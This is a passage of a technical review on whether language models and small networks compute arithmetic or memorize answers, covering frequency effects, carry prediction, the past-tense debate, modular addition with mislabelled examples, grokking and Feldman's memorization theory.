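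However, the variation in the exact effects isn't measurement error, because patching a given prompt with a given counterfactual always has the same effect on the output. When the effect differs between prompts, the connection matters more for one prompt than for the other. Part of this variation may come from the arbitrary choice of counterfactual, and part from one mechanism having a stronger effect on some prompts than on others. But within-task diversity would also produce variation of this kind, and averaging removes the variation from all three sources.

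Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely resample their data and report how much the circuit changes. This protects well against noise, and Makou and colleagues similarly suggest keeping only the connections that most repeated searches select. Neither check would expose the mixture in the hundred-input example, where the average score for a is 0.8 but a does not score 0.8 on any input. The scores for a have a standard deviation of 0.4, so the standard error of their average is 0.04. In almost every resampled dataset, the average would be near 0.8 for a, 0.5 for s and near 0.2 for b, so the search would return a and s again.

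Averaging within groups of similar inputs keeps much of the benefit, provided the researcher knows how to form the groups, as with a fact-recall dataset that separates different kinds of prompt. The group averages are less precise because each covers fewer inputs. With a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.1 for an average over 100 inputs and 0.22 for an average over a group of 20.

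## Evidence from errors: common numbers, rare numbers and carries

Errors are the easiest evidence to collect about a model's mechanisms, because researchers can compare its accuracy on different groups of inputs without access to its activations. In arithmetic, researchers have focused most on how often the numbers occur in the training data and whether the problem involves a carry. Either could plausibly determine whether a network retrieves an answer or computes it.

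### Common and rare numbers

The best-known result on frequency comes from Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022). In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, they tested three 2021 models from EleutherAI, a research group. The training data, an 800-gigabyte English corpus called the Pile, was public, so the researchers could count how often each number occurred in it. They gave GPT-J-6B, the largest of the three models, two solved examples followed by questions like "What is 23 times 18?". The first number in each question was at most 100 and the second was between 1 and 50.

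Accuracy on multiplication was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most common 10% than when it was among the rarest 10%. On addition the gap was 16.8 points. Even the rarer numbers occurred in the corpus millions of times.

No one seems to have directly repeated this experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) still cites a 2023 study for the claim that accuracy follows operand frequency much more closely than model size. A gap of 77.6 points requires an overall error rate of at least 7.8%, so a model that gets 95% of these multiplications right can't have a gap that large.

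The accuracy gap between common and rare numbers could arise because the network has stored more products of common numbers, but a network that computes every answer could show the same gap. Suppose a network multiplies all numbers by one method, and its representation of a number is good enough for that method 95% of the time for common numbers and 20% of the time for rare ones. Its accuracy would be 75 points higher on common numbers even though it had stored no products.

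Rare numbers may also be harder to multiply. The most common tenth contains about ten numbers, almost certainly including 1, 2 and 10, which are easy to multiply by. Size can't explain the whole difference in accuracy, because GPT-J-6B was over 20 points more accurate with 24 than with 23, though this is only one pair. Razeghi and colleagues made no causal claim and warned that confounders might remain. The effect of rarity is even harder to isolate with longer numbers. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) uses one measure, the number of digits in a question, to capture both the splitting of large numbers into tokens and their rarity in training data, so it can't separate the two.

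Razeghi and colleagues also had the model convert units of time. Converting years to months means multiplying by 12. With 16 examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B was right 56.7% of the time, and its accuracy was 58.7 points higher on common combinations of number and unit than on rare ones. Converting decades to years only means adding a zero. With eight examples, the model was right 99.6% of the time and the gap disappeared. So it could apply one rule to both common and rare numbers when the rule was simple enough. Copying a number and adding a zero probably requires much less of the number's representation than multiplying it, so this result doesn't rule out either explanation of the multiplication gap.

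If a model looks answers up, its accuracy should depend specifically on how often the whole calculation occurs in its training data, even among numbers that are equally common on their own. When Razeghi and colleagues ranked the multiplications by how often the first number occurred within five words of the right answer, the accuracy gap grew to 89.9 points. However, common numbers also occur together more often, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the combination.

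Two more recent papers give some support to the idea that models compute on imprecise representations of numbers. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) built a probe that recovers numbers with near-perfect accuracy from the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) of several open models. The precision of the embeddings, as judged by this probe, explained a large portion of the models' errors in elementary arithmetic. Adjusting the embeddings to fit a wave-like pattern more closely reduced the errors. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found nearly the same pattern across families of models, and also reduced errors by strengthening it.

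Changing an embedding doesn't add stored sums or products to the network, so the improvement is easier to explain if the network was computing with those numbers, although a clearer representation might also help it find a stored answer. Imprecise embeddings explain the frequency gap only if they belong to the rarer numbers. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found a link between how often terms occur in training data and how models represent facts about them, but it didn't study arithmetic.

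A cleaner approach keeps the calculation the same and changes how it is written. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that models did much worse when the numbers were formatted in unfamiliar ways, and that a few examples in the prompt helped substantially. The examples don't supply the answer, so presumably the models could already do much of the arithmetic and had trouble reading the numbers.

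A model can also use frequency itself to choose an answer. To decide which of two countries is larger, it could pick the one that occurred more often in its training data, and it would often be right. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found that a frequency heuristic dominated in OLMo-2 1B early in training, between steps 200 and 1,000, on tasks such as comparing countries by area and people by birth year. A frequency effect partway through training may therefore come from a method that the finished model no longer uses.

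### Guessing a carry before it arrives

People adding on paper start on the right, so they know about a carry before they write the digit it affects. A language model writes the leading digit first. Unless it works out the rest of the sum beforehand, it has to predict whether a carry will arrive. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models do this by checking only the next column to the right. For 147 + 293, the steps would be:

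1. Add the hundreds digits: 1 + 2 = 3.
2. Add the tens digits: 4 + 9 = 13. This produces a carry whatever the units are.
3. Write 3 + 1 = 4, which is the right first digit of 440.

In 147 + 255, the tens digits add to 9. A carry from the units would bring them to 10, so the answer starts with 4 if the units carry and 3 if they don't. The units add to 12, so the correct answer is 402, but a model that uses only the tens digits to predict the carry into the hundreds can't reliably get the first digit right.

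With random digits, the tens digits alone do not determine the carry in 10% of sums, because 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits add to 9. Guessing the carry by coin flip in these cases gives the right first digit in 95% of all sums.

Adding more numbers makes larger carries possible. The units digits of four numbers can add to as much as 36, so the carry into the tens can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. If the tens digits add to 28, the carry out of the tens is 2 when the incoming carry is 0 or 1, and 3 when it is 2 or 3. The outgoing carry depends on the incoming one whenever the sum of the tens digits ends in 7, 8 or 9. A sum of random digits is equally likely to end in any digit, so this happens 30% of the time. Flipping a coin between the two possible carries in those cases gives the right first digit in 85% of all sums.

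| Numbers added | Next column leaves the carry open | First digit right with coin flips | Prediction by Baeumel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 95% | 97.4% |
| 3 | 20% | 90% | 92.8% |
| 4 | 30% | 85% | 87.8% |
| 6 | 50% | 75% | 77.3% |
| 10 | 90% | 55% | 55.5% |

The published predictions are higher because Baeumel and colleagues treat every possible column sum as equally likely. Two digits can add to anything from 0 to 18, so a sum of 9 counts as one case in 19, although it is the most common sum.

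Three open models were tested on three-digit numbers. Two of them, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, write one digit per token. When the prompt contained one solved example and two numbers to add, Gemma got the first digit right 98.0% of the time and Mistral 97.5%, which seems to confirm the prediction of 97.4% almost exactly.

The match is partly a coincidence, because two errors in the prediction roughly cancel. The prediction assumes that the models get the first digit right in 50% of open cases, but they do much better. Baeumel and colleagues tested these cases separately, with 100 sums in which a carry arrives and 100 in which it doesn't. Mistral got the first digit right on 77% of the sums with a carry and 71% of those without, and Gemma on 81% and 86%. However, open cases are also nearly twice as common with random digits as the prediction assumes.

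These results also suggest that the models use some information from the units column. If the two sets are otherwise alike, a model that ignored the units would guess a carry equally often in both, so its two accuracies would add to 100%. For example, if it guessed a carry 70% of the time, it would be right on 70% of the sums with a carry and 30% of those without. The actual accuracies add to 148% for Mistral and 167% for Gemma.

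Baeumel and colleagues also trained probes on the models' activations at the point where they produce the first digit. In Mistral and Gemma, the probes recovered the units digit of the answer less than 24% of the time at every layer, compared with about 10% by chance, and did notably better on the tens digit. The researchers take this as evidence that the models do not use the units at that point. But a model only needs to represent whether the units add to 10 or more, which it could do without representing the digit itself.

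The third model, Llama-3-8B, writes three digits per token and got every sum in both difficult sets right. It needs two tokens for a six-digit answer, and its accuracy on the last digit of the first token dropped sharply when a carry had to pass through a column whose digits add to 9 at the start of the second token, as in 111,382 + 111,634. So Llama-3 handles this kind of carry well or badly depending on where the token boundary falls.

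With four numbers and no example in the prompt, Gemma got the first digit right 83.4% of the time and Mistral 79.2%, fairly close to the 85% expected from coin flips. The comparison is rough, because the operands' leading digits weren't uniformly random and many totals had four digits. It is also unclear why a model would flip coins. If the tens digits of four numbers add to 27, only a carry of 3 from the units changes the carry into the hundreds, and random units produce a 3 just 2.1% of the time. A model that checked one column and guessed according to such odds would be right about 95% of the time, so limited lookahead alone doesn't explain why accuracy falls so far.

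### A hard limit or a noisy estimate

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose instead that, for each column, the model estimates one continuous quantity from all the columns to its right and rounds it down to get the carry. In 147 + 255, the tens add to 9 and the units to 12, so the quantity for the hundreds column is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02 and the carry is 1. In 147 + 293, the quantity is 1.3 + 0.10 = 1.40 and the carry is also 1. A slightly low estimate would give the wrong carry in the first sum but not in the second.

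They tested this on Qwen3-4B with 10,000 additions of three long numbers. Errors were most frequent where the quantity was close to a whole number and rarest where it was halfway between two. A formula that adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the estimate fitted the error rates fairly well (R² = 0.80). The standard deviation rose to 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five. Growing noise in a single mechanism could explain why longer lists of numbers are harder to add.

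The two accounts give different predictions for sums like 161 + 241. This sum and 147 + 255 both equal 402, and the quantity is 1.02 in both cases, so they should be equally hard for a model that uses a noisy estimate. But the tens digits of 161 and 241 add to 10, which guarantees a carry, so this sum should be easy for a model with one-digit lookahead. Baeumel and colleagues' test of guaranteed carries doesn't show which account is right, because it includes column sums from 10 to 18, most of which are far from the threshold.

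Published results on larger models leave the question open too. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested several models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 10,000 additions of two numbers with up to 100 digits each. Two kinds of error, misalignment and close carry, accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a misalignment error, the model shifts one number sideways before adding. GPT-5 made mostly misalignment errors, and it did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, so that all its number tokens contained three digits. In a close carry error, the model carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10.

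These column totals include any incoming carry. A total of 10 may be a digit sum of 9 plus a carry or a digit sum of 10 with no carry, and one-digit lookahead can resolve only the second case. With random digits, only about half of all close carries are open in Baeumel and colleagues' sense, so counts that combine open carries with the rest can't distinguish between the accounts.

Bie and colleagues also examined where the first close carry error occurs in sums with exactly 15 close carries. The results often roughly fitted a formula in which every close carry fails independently with the same probability. The fit was best for Gemma 3 27B. Several other models made fewer errors at the last close carry than expected.

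If a network's failure rate on close carries stays the same however many it has already got right in a sum, it probably doesn't use a reliable method for some sums and an unreliable one for others. Suppose it used a reliable method for half of its sums and a method that failed on 20% of close carries for the other half. The first close carry would fail in 10% of sums. Most sums with the first ten close carries correct would be ones where the network used the reliable method, so the eleventh would fail in only about 2% of them. A network with a constant failure rate could still change mechanisms from one digit to the next.

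Carry effects also vary with the task. *Close enough?* (2026) applied Wen and colleagues' formula to multiplication, where carries can be much larger, and the formula fitted worse than a flat line. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy generally fell as numbers got longer, but among numbers of the same length it didn't fall steadily as carry chains grew. This may be because writing out the steps removes much of the need to guess.

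### Switching or strain

In both accounts of carries, one mechanism does the same thing on every sum. It succeeds on 147 + 293 but often fails on 147 + 255 because the second sum requires more information or precision than the mechanism has. Accuracy can therefore differ a lot between sums, or between common and rare numbers, even if the network uses the same mechanism for all of them.

A gradual decline in accuracy as operands become rarer would not distinguish strain from a switch between mechanisms. Strain should lower accuracy gradually, but a switch could appear to do the same if the frequency at which accuracy suddenly drops differs between numbers. If ten numbers each switched from lookup to a less accurate computation at a different frequency, their average accuracy would fall in ten small steps, which would look gradual.

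The form of a wrong answer is often more informative than the error rate. If a model answers 302 to 147 + 255, the last two digits are right and the first is too low by one. A missed carry would produce exactly this error, and the model is unlikely to have stored 302 as the answer. The correct answer, 402, would not provide this evidence, so errors reveal most about the inputs that are hard for a model and almost nothing about those it always gets right.

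The same errors can be consistent with more than one mechanism. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when calculations that models had got wrong inside word problems were posed again on their own, the models did significantly better. The paper hypothesizes that the models rely mainly on memorized arithmetic, which works less well in an unfamiliar context. But a model that computes the answer might also do better without a word problem to handle at the same time. The study also retested only calculations that had gone wrong, so if errors are partly random, we would expect some improvement even if the context had no effect.

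*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) combines error data with internal measurements. The researchers used problems written in numerals to locate a circuit, then measured how much models relied on it for problems written in words. Models relied on it more when they answered correctly, and accuracy was near zero where they relied on it least. This suggests that some wrong answers occur because the network uses its usual circuit too little, which error rates alone could not show. But this is a correlation, and only an intervention could show that using the circuit more would have corrected those answers.

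## Evidence from controlled training: learning a rule while memorizing its exceptions

The training data of a large language model is too big for anyone to know which sums the model could have memorized. Researchers avoid this problem by training small networks on data they made themselves. Most examples follow a rule, and the rest, called exceptions, have labels that break it. The rule alone can't produce an exception's label, so a network that reproduces it must have stored something about that example. Researchers can then check whether the stored answers and the rule depend on different parts of the network.

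### One network or two routes for verbs

Psychologists and linguists argued over a similar question in the 1980s, using English verbs. Children learn the past tense in roughly three stages. At first they use a few common forms, mostly irregular ones like "came" and "went", and get them right. Later they can add "-ed" to an invented verb, turning "rick" into "ricked", but they also start saying "comed". Eventually they use the correct irregular forms again and still add "-ed" to new verbs.

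In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland's *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* described a network that went through stages similar to those of children learning the past tense. A rule plus a list of exceptions would also explain these stages, but the network had neither, and none of its units stood for a verb or for the rule. Its input units represented sounds in the verb's stem, its output units represented sounds in the past tense, and a single layer of connections joined every input to every output.

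Rumelhart and McClelland explained how this worked with a toy network of eight inputs and eight outputs. Each input pattern turns on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to keep the first two and swap 7 with 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. One of the 18 possible patterns, 1-4-7, is an exception and stays the same. They first trained the network on the exception and one regular pattern, and it learned both fairly well. Then they trained it on all 18. After 10 rounds, the network was applying the rule to the exception too. After 40 rounds, it still got the exception wrong more than half the time, and after 500 it nearly always got it right.

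A simplified set of weights shows how one layer can learn a rule and also memorize its exceptions. Suppose output unit 7 turns on when its total input is above zero. It receives +3 from input 8, −3 from input 7, +2 from input 1, +2 from input 4, and nothing from the other inputs.

| Input pattern | Total for output 7 | Output 7 | Follows the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-5-8 | +3 | On | Yes |
| 2-5-7 | −3 | Off | Yes |
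| 1-5-7 | 2 − 3 = −1 | Off | Yes |
| 1-4-7 | 2 + 2 − 3 = +1 | On | No, this is the exception |

None of these connections affects only the exception. The one from input 1, for example, affects the total for all six patterns that contain unit 1. Setting that connection to zero makes the network get 1-4-7 wrong but none of the regular patterns, while setting the −3 to zero makes it get regular patterns like 1-5-7 wrong but not 1-4-7. So even a network that handles every input with one sum can show a double dissociation between a rule and its exception.

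In 1988, Pinker and Prince's *On Language and Connectionism* made eight objections to the verb model, including that it hadn't mastered the past tense. *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs*, a later comparison that favoured symbolic methods, counted wrong or ambiguous answers for 37 of the 86 unfamiliar verbs on which Rumelhart and McClelland had tested the model. Pinker and Prince instead proposed two routes, a default rule for regular verbs and a memory in which similar irregular verbs form clusters.

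They pointed out that irregular verbs often come in groups that sound alike, such as "blow", "grow" and "throw", whereas a regular verb can sound like anything. But sound alone doesn't determine which verbs are irregular, since "flow" and "glow" are regular, or what form an irregular verb takes, since "ring" becomes "rang" and "wring" becomes "wrung". A network that receives only the sound of the stem cannot tell "ring" from "wring". This is a serious problem for the 1986 model, but it comes from the model's input, and a single network that also received the verb's identity could distinguish the two.

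Neither side has clearly won. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) wrote that it "is not clear who 'won' the debate". McClelland and Patterson argue that people acquire regular forms gradually and that both sound and meaning influence them, which would be expected of a single network but not of a uniform rule. Kirov and Cotterell reopened the debate in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018) with a more modern network that overcame many of the old criticisms. *Are we there yet?* (2019) acknowledged this but found that the newer model was still poor at capturing fine differences between individual verbs.

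The debate was always about people, though. In a letter about their paper, Pinker and Prince said they had never claimed that such networks were in principle unable to learn the past tense. With an artificial network, researchers can examine the network directly to find where it represents the rule and the exceptions.

### Modular addition with false answers

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, for instance, 60 + 50 equals 13, because 110 − 97 = 13. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on this task after replacing some of the answers with random ones. The network in their main experiment had one hidden layer of 500 neurons. They trained it on half of the 97² = 9,409 possible pairs of numbers, with random answers for 35% of the training pairs, or about 1,650. The network learned nearly all the training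 answers, including the false ones, and still got nearly 100% of the held-out pairs right.

Modular addition is a convenient choice because researchers know what a neuron that computes the rule looks like. Each hidden neuron has 97 weights for the first number, m, one for each value it can take. It has another 97 for the second number, n, and 97 for the possible answers, q. In a neuron that computes the rule, each of these sets of weights forms a wave. If the wave goes through k cycles over the 97 values, let ω = 2πk/97. Leaving out the starting points of the waves, the neuron does the following:

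1. It adds cos(ωm) and cos(ωn).
2. It squares the total. This produces the product 2cos(ωm)cos(ωn), which equals cos(ω(m + n)) + cos(ω(m − n)).
3. It multiplies the result by cos(ωq) for each possible answer. One of the resulting terms is ½cos(ω(m + n − q)).

For 60 + 50 and the answer 13, m + n − q is 97, which is a whole number of cycles at every frequency, so the cosine is always 1. For a wrong answer, the cosines differ between frequencies and mostly cancel when the network adds up its neurons. The unwanted terms from steps 2 and 3 also cancel, because the waves start at random points.

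To find these neurons, Doshi and colleagues split each set of weights into its component frequencies, as one might split a sound into pure tones. If the strengths of the components are c₁, c₂ and so on, the score is

IPR = Σc⁴ / (Σc²)²

where IPR stands for inverse participation ratio. It equals 1 if all the strength is in one component and 1/97 if the strength is spread evenly over 97. A neuron's score is the average over its three sets of weights. In the trained network the scores fell into two clusters, one high and one low.

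The researchers then removed neurons one at a time. When they started with the lowest-scoring neurons, the network gradually stopped giving the false answers, while its accuracy on held-out pairs and on training pairs with true labels stayed high. When they started with the highest-scoring neurons, accuracy on both of those groups fell, but the network kept giving the false answers.

This is a stronger double dissociation than most. Doshi and colleagues ranked the neurons by their weights, not by the effect of removing them, so they couldn't have selected neurons whose removal happened to give lopsided results. They also had a mathematical account of how the high-scoring neurons perform addition.

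The two groups of neurons are separate but work in parallel, because the network's output is a sum over all 500 neurons. A periodic neuron has no information about whether a pair is an exception, so it adds to the output for the true sum on every pair. Training pushes the output for the labelled answer towards 1 and all other outputs towards 0. On an exception, the memorizing neurons therefore have to cancel the periodic neurons' contribution as well as produce the labelled answer. For example, if the periodic neurons contribute 1 to the answer 13 on 60 + 50, but the training label is 40, the memorizing neurons have to contribute −1 to 13 and +1 to 40.

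Regularization, a family of techniques that discourage a network from fitting every detail of its data, changes the balance. The best-known technique is weight decay, which penalizes large weights. With the same data and increasing weight decay, Doshi and colleagues got these results:

| Weight decay | Training labels the network learned | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all, true and false | Near 100% |
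| 5 | The true ones and some false ones | Near 100% |
| 15 | Only the true ones, about 65% of the total | Near 100% |
| 20 | Almost none by the end | Near chance |

At a weight decay of 15, the network gave the true sum even for pairs that were always mislabelled in its training data. Almost all its neurons were periodic. Training with regularization had two phases. The network first learned both the rule and the false labels, and then its accuracy on the training labels dropped suddenly as it lost the false ones. At a weight decay of 20, the penalty eventually shrank all the weights to almost zero, and the network lost the rule too.

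Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also left mostly periodic neurons. This makes sense because the rule needs at most 49 frequencies, so a network with 500 neurons can have several neurons at each frequency and tolerate losing one. With batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output, the memorizing neurons remained, but the network learned smaller multipliers for them. In one-layer transformers and in networks with an extra layer, only weight decay reliably removed the false answers, so the effects of the other two techniques seem to depend on the architecture.

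### Why a rule can be cheaper than a list

One explanation for the effect of weight decay comes from research on grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found that a small network can fit its training data perfectly, fail on everything else, and then, after much more training, start getting unseen examples right. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute this to a difference in efficiency between memorizing examples and learning a rule. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small parameter norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). Memorizing becomes less efficient with each additional example, while a rule that already covers the new example doesn't have to change.

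Suppose storing one answer adds 1 unit to the sum of squared weights, and the rule needs 1,500 units to produce logits of the same size.

| Training examples | Cost of memorizing them all | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 1,500 |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 6,000 | 6,000 | 1,500 |

With fewer than 1,500 examples, weight decay favours the list, and with more it favours the rule. On this account, grokking happens when the dataset is larger than this but the network learns the list faster than the rule. The network then slowly replaces the list with the rule, which needs smaller weights.

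The same arithmetic extends to exceptions. Suppose 300 of the 6,000 examples have false labels, and each takes 2 units to store because the stored answer must also cancel the rule's answer. Memorizing everything takes about 6,000 units, while the rule plus the 300 exceptions takes 1,500 + 600 = 2,100. The rule alone takes 1,500 but gets the 300 exceptions wrong. Doubling the weight decay doubles the penalty on both the list and the rule, so the crossover between them stays the same. It also doubles the penalty for storing the exceptions, and when weight decay is strong enough, that penalty outweighs the benefit of getting them right. This would explain why the network in Doshi and colleagues' experiment kept all the false answers without weight decay and dropped them with strong weight decay.

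Varma and colleagues tested whether memorizing requires larger weights than using the rule, in one-layer transformers that added numbers modulo 113. To get networks that could only memorize, they trained on completely random labels. To get networks that relied almost entirely on the rule, they trained on large datasets and checked that over 95% of the size of the logits came from wave-like components. To produce a given logit, the memorizing networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, but the rule networks didn't. However, the size of the weights needed varied a lot between training runs, and some memorizing networks needed smaller weights than the rule networks.

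The theory also predicted an effect that nobody had reported. If a network learns the rule from a large dataset and then trains on a subset smaller than the crossover, it should lose the rule, because memorizing the subset takes smaller weights than applying the rule. In the experiments, accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 100% to near zero. The subset size at which this happened hardly depended on the strength of the weight decay, as the theory requires.

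Near the crossover, a network might also end up with some of each mechanism. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, each on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 possible pairs, and at least six finished with middling accuracy on unseen pairs, including one at 83%. Many others stayed at a middling level for millions of passes through the data before learning the rule completely, so some of the six might also have learned it completely with more training.

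Efficiency can't fully explain grokking, because networks sometimes grok without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that ordinary training has a similar but weaker effect to weight decay. Networks also don't always memorize examples before learning the rule. Maltoni and Ferrara (2024), in *Arithmetic with language models*, trained a small transformer on 12,288 additions of seven-digit binary numbers. It learned both the training sums and unseen ones in fewer than 50 passes through the data, with no delay between the two. Random answers to the same inputs were slower to learn and harder to store, and the network had memorized only 87.8% of them after 1,000 passes.

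### False answers that depend on the rule

In the modular addition experiment, removing the neurons that computed the rule left the memorized answers intact. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Reason to Rote*, using small language models with four or eight layers. They trained the models from scratch on two tasks, with false answers for 5% of the training examples.

In the first task, the models added four-digit numbers. They trained on 40,000 sums, so about 2,000 had false answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. Every digit of a false answer differed from the true one (here 5485), so adding a column correctly never gave a digit of the false answer. The second task used questions like "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The training data included, as separate facts, that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen. To answer a new question of this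 kind, a model has to find the intermediate person (here Drew) and then look up that person's crush. For a question with a false answer, it could in principle ignore the intermediate person and memorize the answer.

By the end of training, the models were almost perfect on the true labels, the false labels and new examples. They learned the rule first. By step 4,000, the addition model gave the true answer to almost all the sums with false labels, even though it had never seen those answers. It began to memorize the false labels only after step 5,000.

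Du and colleagues tested whether the finished models handle the exceptions by bypassing the rule and retrieving the false answer, or by computing the true answer every time and then overriding it. They converted the addition model's internal state after each layer into a prediction of the answer's first digit. On sums with false labels, the prediction after the third of four layers was the true digit about 50% of the time and the memorized one about 10%. After the last layer, it was nearly always the memorized digit. In the two-hop task, a probe at the sixth of eight layers recovered the true answer to falsely labelled questions more than 30% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

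These results suggest overriding, but a model might compute the true answer without using it. To test this, Du and colleagues removed the information about the intermediate person from the two-hop model's residual stream, until a probe could identify that person less than 10% of the time. This substantially reduced the probability of the memorized answers, especially at the third layer, and the effect was even larger on new questions. For comparison, they also removed a random direction and an average one, which helps rule out that any similar disturbance would have done the same. The model seems to have used Drew as part of the cue for retrieving the false answer.

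The circuits for true and false answers also overlapped heavily, and the circuit for the rule looked like a subset of the one for memorized answers. Overlap alone would be weak evidence, because unrelated tasks share many components, but it is consistent with the result of the intervention.

The results for attention heads were more mixed. In the addition model, ablating two heads that read the leading digits damaged the rule for the answer's first digit badly and the memorized answers less. Ablating two heads that read the second digits harmed the memorized answers to a similar degree but affected the rule only mildly. This is to be expected, because the rule for the first digit depends mostly on the leading digits and a possible carry, while recognizing one particular sum among 40,000 requires the other digits as well.

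The memorized answers usually became less likely but didn't disappear, so Du and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't use a "look-up mechanism", meaning one that fails whenever part of its key is missing. The false answers still come from lookup in the broader sense, since each is stored for one particular input. The model spreads the cues for retrieving each answer over several digits and intermediate results.

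Du and colleagues then looked for the change that made the addition model give a false answer. They compared the finished model's activations with those of a copy saved at step 1,000, when it still gave the true sums. Rumelhart and McClelland had considered a similar comparison of weights, treating a stored association as the difference between a network's weights with and without it. The neuron that mattered most for the false answer 3536 + 4028 = 6108 was normally active when the sum was between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. The true sum is 7,564, but the neuron's activation on this input fell from 2.07 at step 1,000 to 0.18 in the finished model, although its overall pattern on other sums had barely changed.

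A single neuron is only an illustration, so they also replaced the activations of whole MLP layers with those from the earlier copy. In the higher layers, this made the model much worse at giving the memorized answers but had little effect on new sums. The memorized answers therefore depend on small changes to neurons that also take part in ordinary addition.

Part of the disagreement with Doshi and colleagues probably comes from the number of layers. Their main network has only one hidden layer, so a memorizing neuron never receives the output of a periodic one and can't build on the rule's result. This makes separate groups of neurons close to the only possible arrangement. A deeper network can compute something in one layer and adjust it in the next. But the tasks and the share of false labels also differed, so confirming this explanation would require an experiment that varied only the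 depth.

In both experiments, the network still computes the rule on the exceptions. Neither experiment found a gate that turns the rule off for memorized inputs.

### When memorizing improves accuracy

So far, the memorized answers have been useless outside the training set. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a learner often has to memorize to be accurate on new data. He measures memorization by comparing models trained with and without an example:

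memorization = P(label reproduced after training with the example) − P(label reproduced after training without it)

Suppose models produce "went" 98% of the time when "go → went" is in their training data, and 1% of the time when only that pair is left out. The score is the difference, 0.97, so the models memorized the pair. For "walk → walked", the two figures might be 99% and 98%, which gives a score of 0.01.

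Feldman's argument concerns data with a long tail, meaning many kinds of example that are each rare. A collection of bird photographs might include thousands of combinations of species, angle and background, many of which occur only once. It goes as follows:

1. If a kind of example occurs once in the training data, and nothing else in the data predicts its label, the learner can get that kind right only by memorizing the one label it has.
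2. Some of these single examples belong to kinds that are common enough to turn up again in new data. Others are freaks that will practically never recur.
3. From one example, the learner can't tell which it has.
4. In long-tailed data, the kinds that will recur make up a substantial share of the total.
5. So a learner that wants nearly the best possible accuracy has to memorize the freaks too.

He calculates how much a learner's error rate rises when it doesn't fit one-of-a-kind examples, using a dataset of 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the frequency of each kind is inversely proportional to its rank. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind in the dataset. Each one the learner fails to fit adds about 0.47/50,000 to its expected error rate. If there are ten equally common labels and the learner guesses, it gets 90% of these examples wrong, so its error rate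 rises by about 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points. The best possible error rate in this example is about 15%.

Feldman's argument applies only when the rest of the data doesn't determine the label. When it does, he says, memorizing a mislabelled example is unnecessary and can be harmful. In the two addition experiments, the correct answers to the false sums can be worked out from thousands of other sums. The argument fits "went" better, since nobody could predict it from any number of regular verbs. Memorizing is therefore much less useful for a model learning arithmetic than for one learning verbs or facts.

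*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) claims to be the first test of the theory on language tasks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites supporting results for images and text but says it is unclear how far the theory's assumptions hold for more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare items can help a model handle new combinations of them. If so, the model would look up some of the parts it uses in computation, as someone adding on paper recalls single-digit sums.

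### From small networks to large ones

Large language models differ from these networks in ways that could change the result. Doshi and colleagues could recognize the neurons that compute modular addition because they knew the formula, but nobody has a comparable formula for most of what a language model does. Varma and colleagues expect circuits to differ in efficiency in larger models too, but their account of grokking assumes one group of circuits that memorizes and another that generalizes, with nothing in between. Realistic tasks may well have many intermediate circuits, such as one that implements a rule covering fifty sums. Du and colleagues note that their models were small and began with no knowledge of arithmetic, whereas a pretrained model may already have both a circuit for addition and memorized answers when it gets a new example.

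A more basic difference is that the false labels make memorization detectable, because the stored and computed answers disagree. If a language model has stored the answer to "2 + 2", it has almost certainly stored 4, which an adder would also produce. Feldman's measure wouldn't detect this memorization, because a model trained without "2 + 2 = 4" would probably compute 4 anyway. The score would be near zero even if the model trained with it used only the stored answer. Ablating the stored answer might not reveal it either, since the adder could still produce 4.

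Damaging the adder is more informative, because any sums the network still gets right must come from another source. In the modular addition network, removing the periodic neurons lowered accuracy on correctly labeled training pairs as well as on new ones, so the network had apparently not stored most of the answers the rule could produce. But every training pair there appeared equally often. A language model may see a common sum many times before it learns to add, and both the repetition and the lack of a rule would make it more likely to store the answer.

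## Evidence from interventions: how language models add numbers

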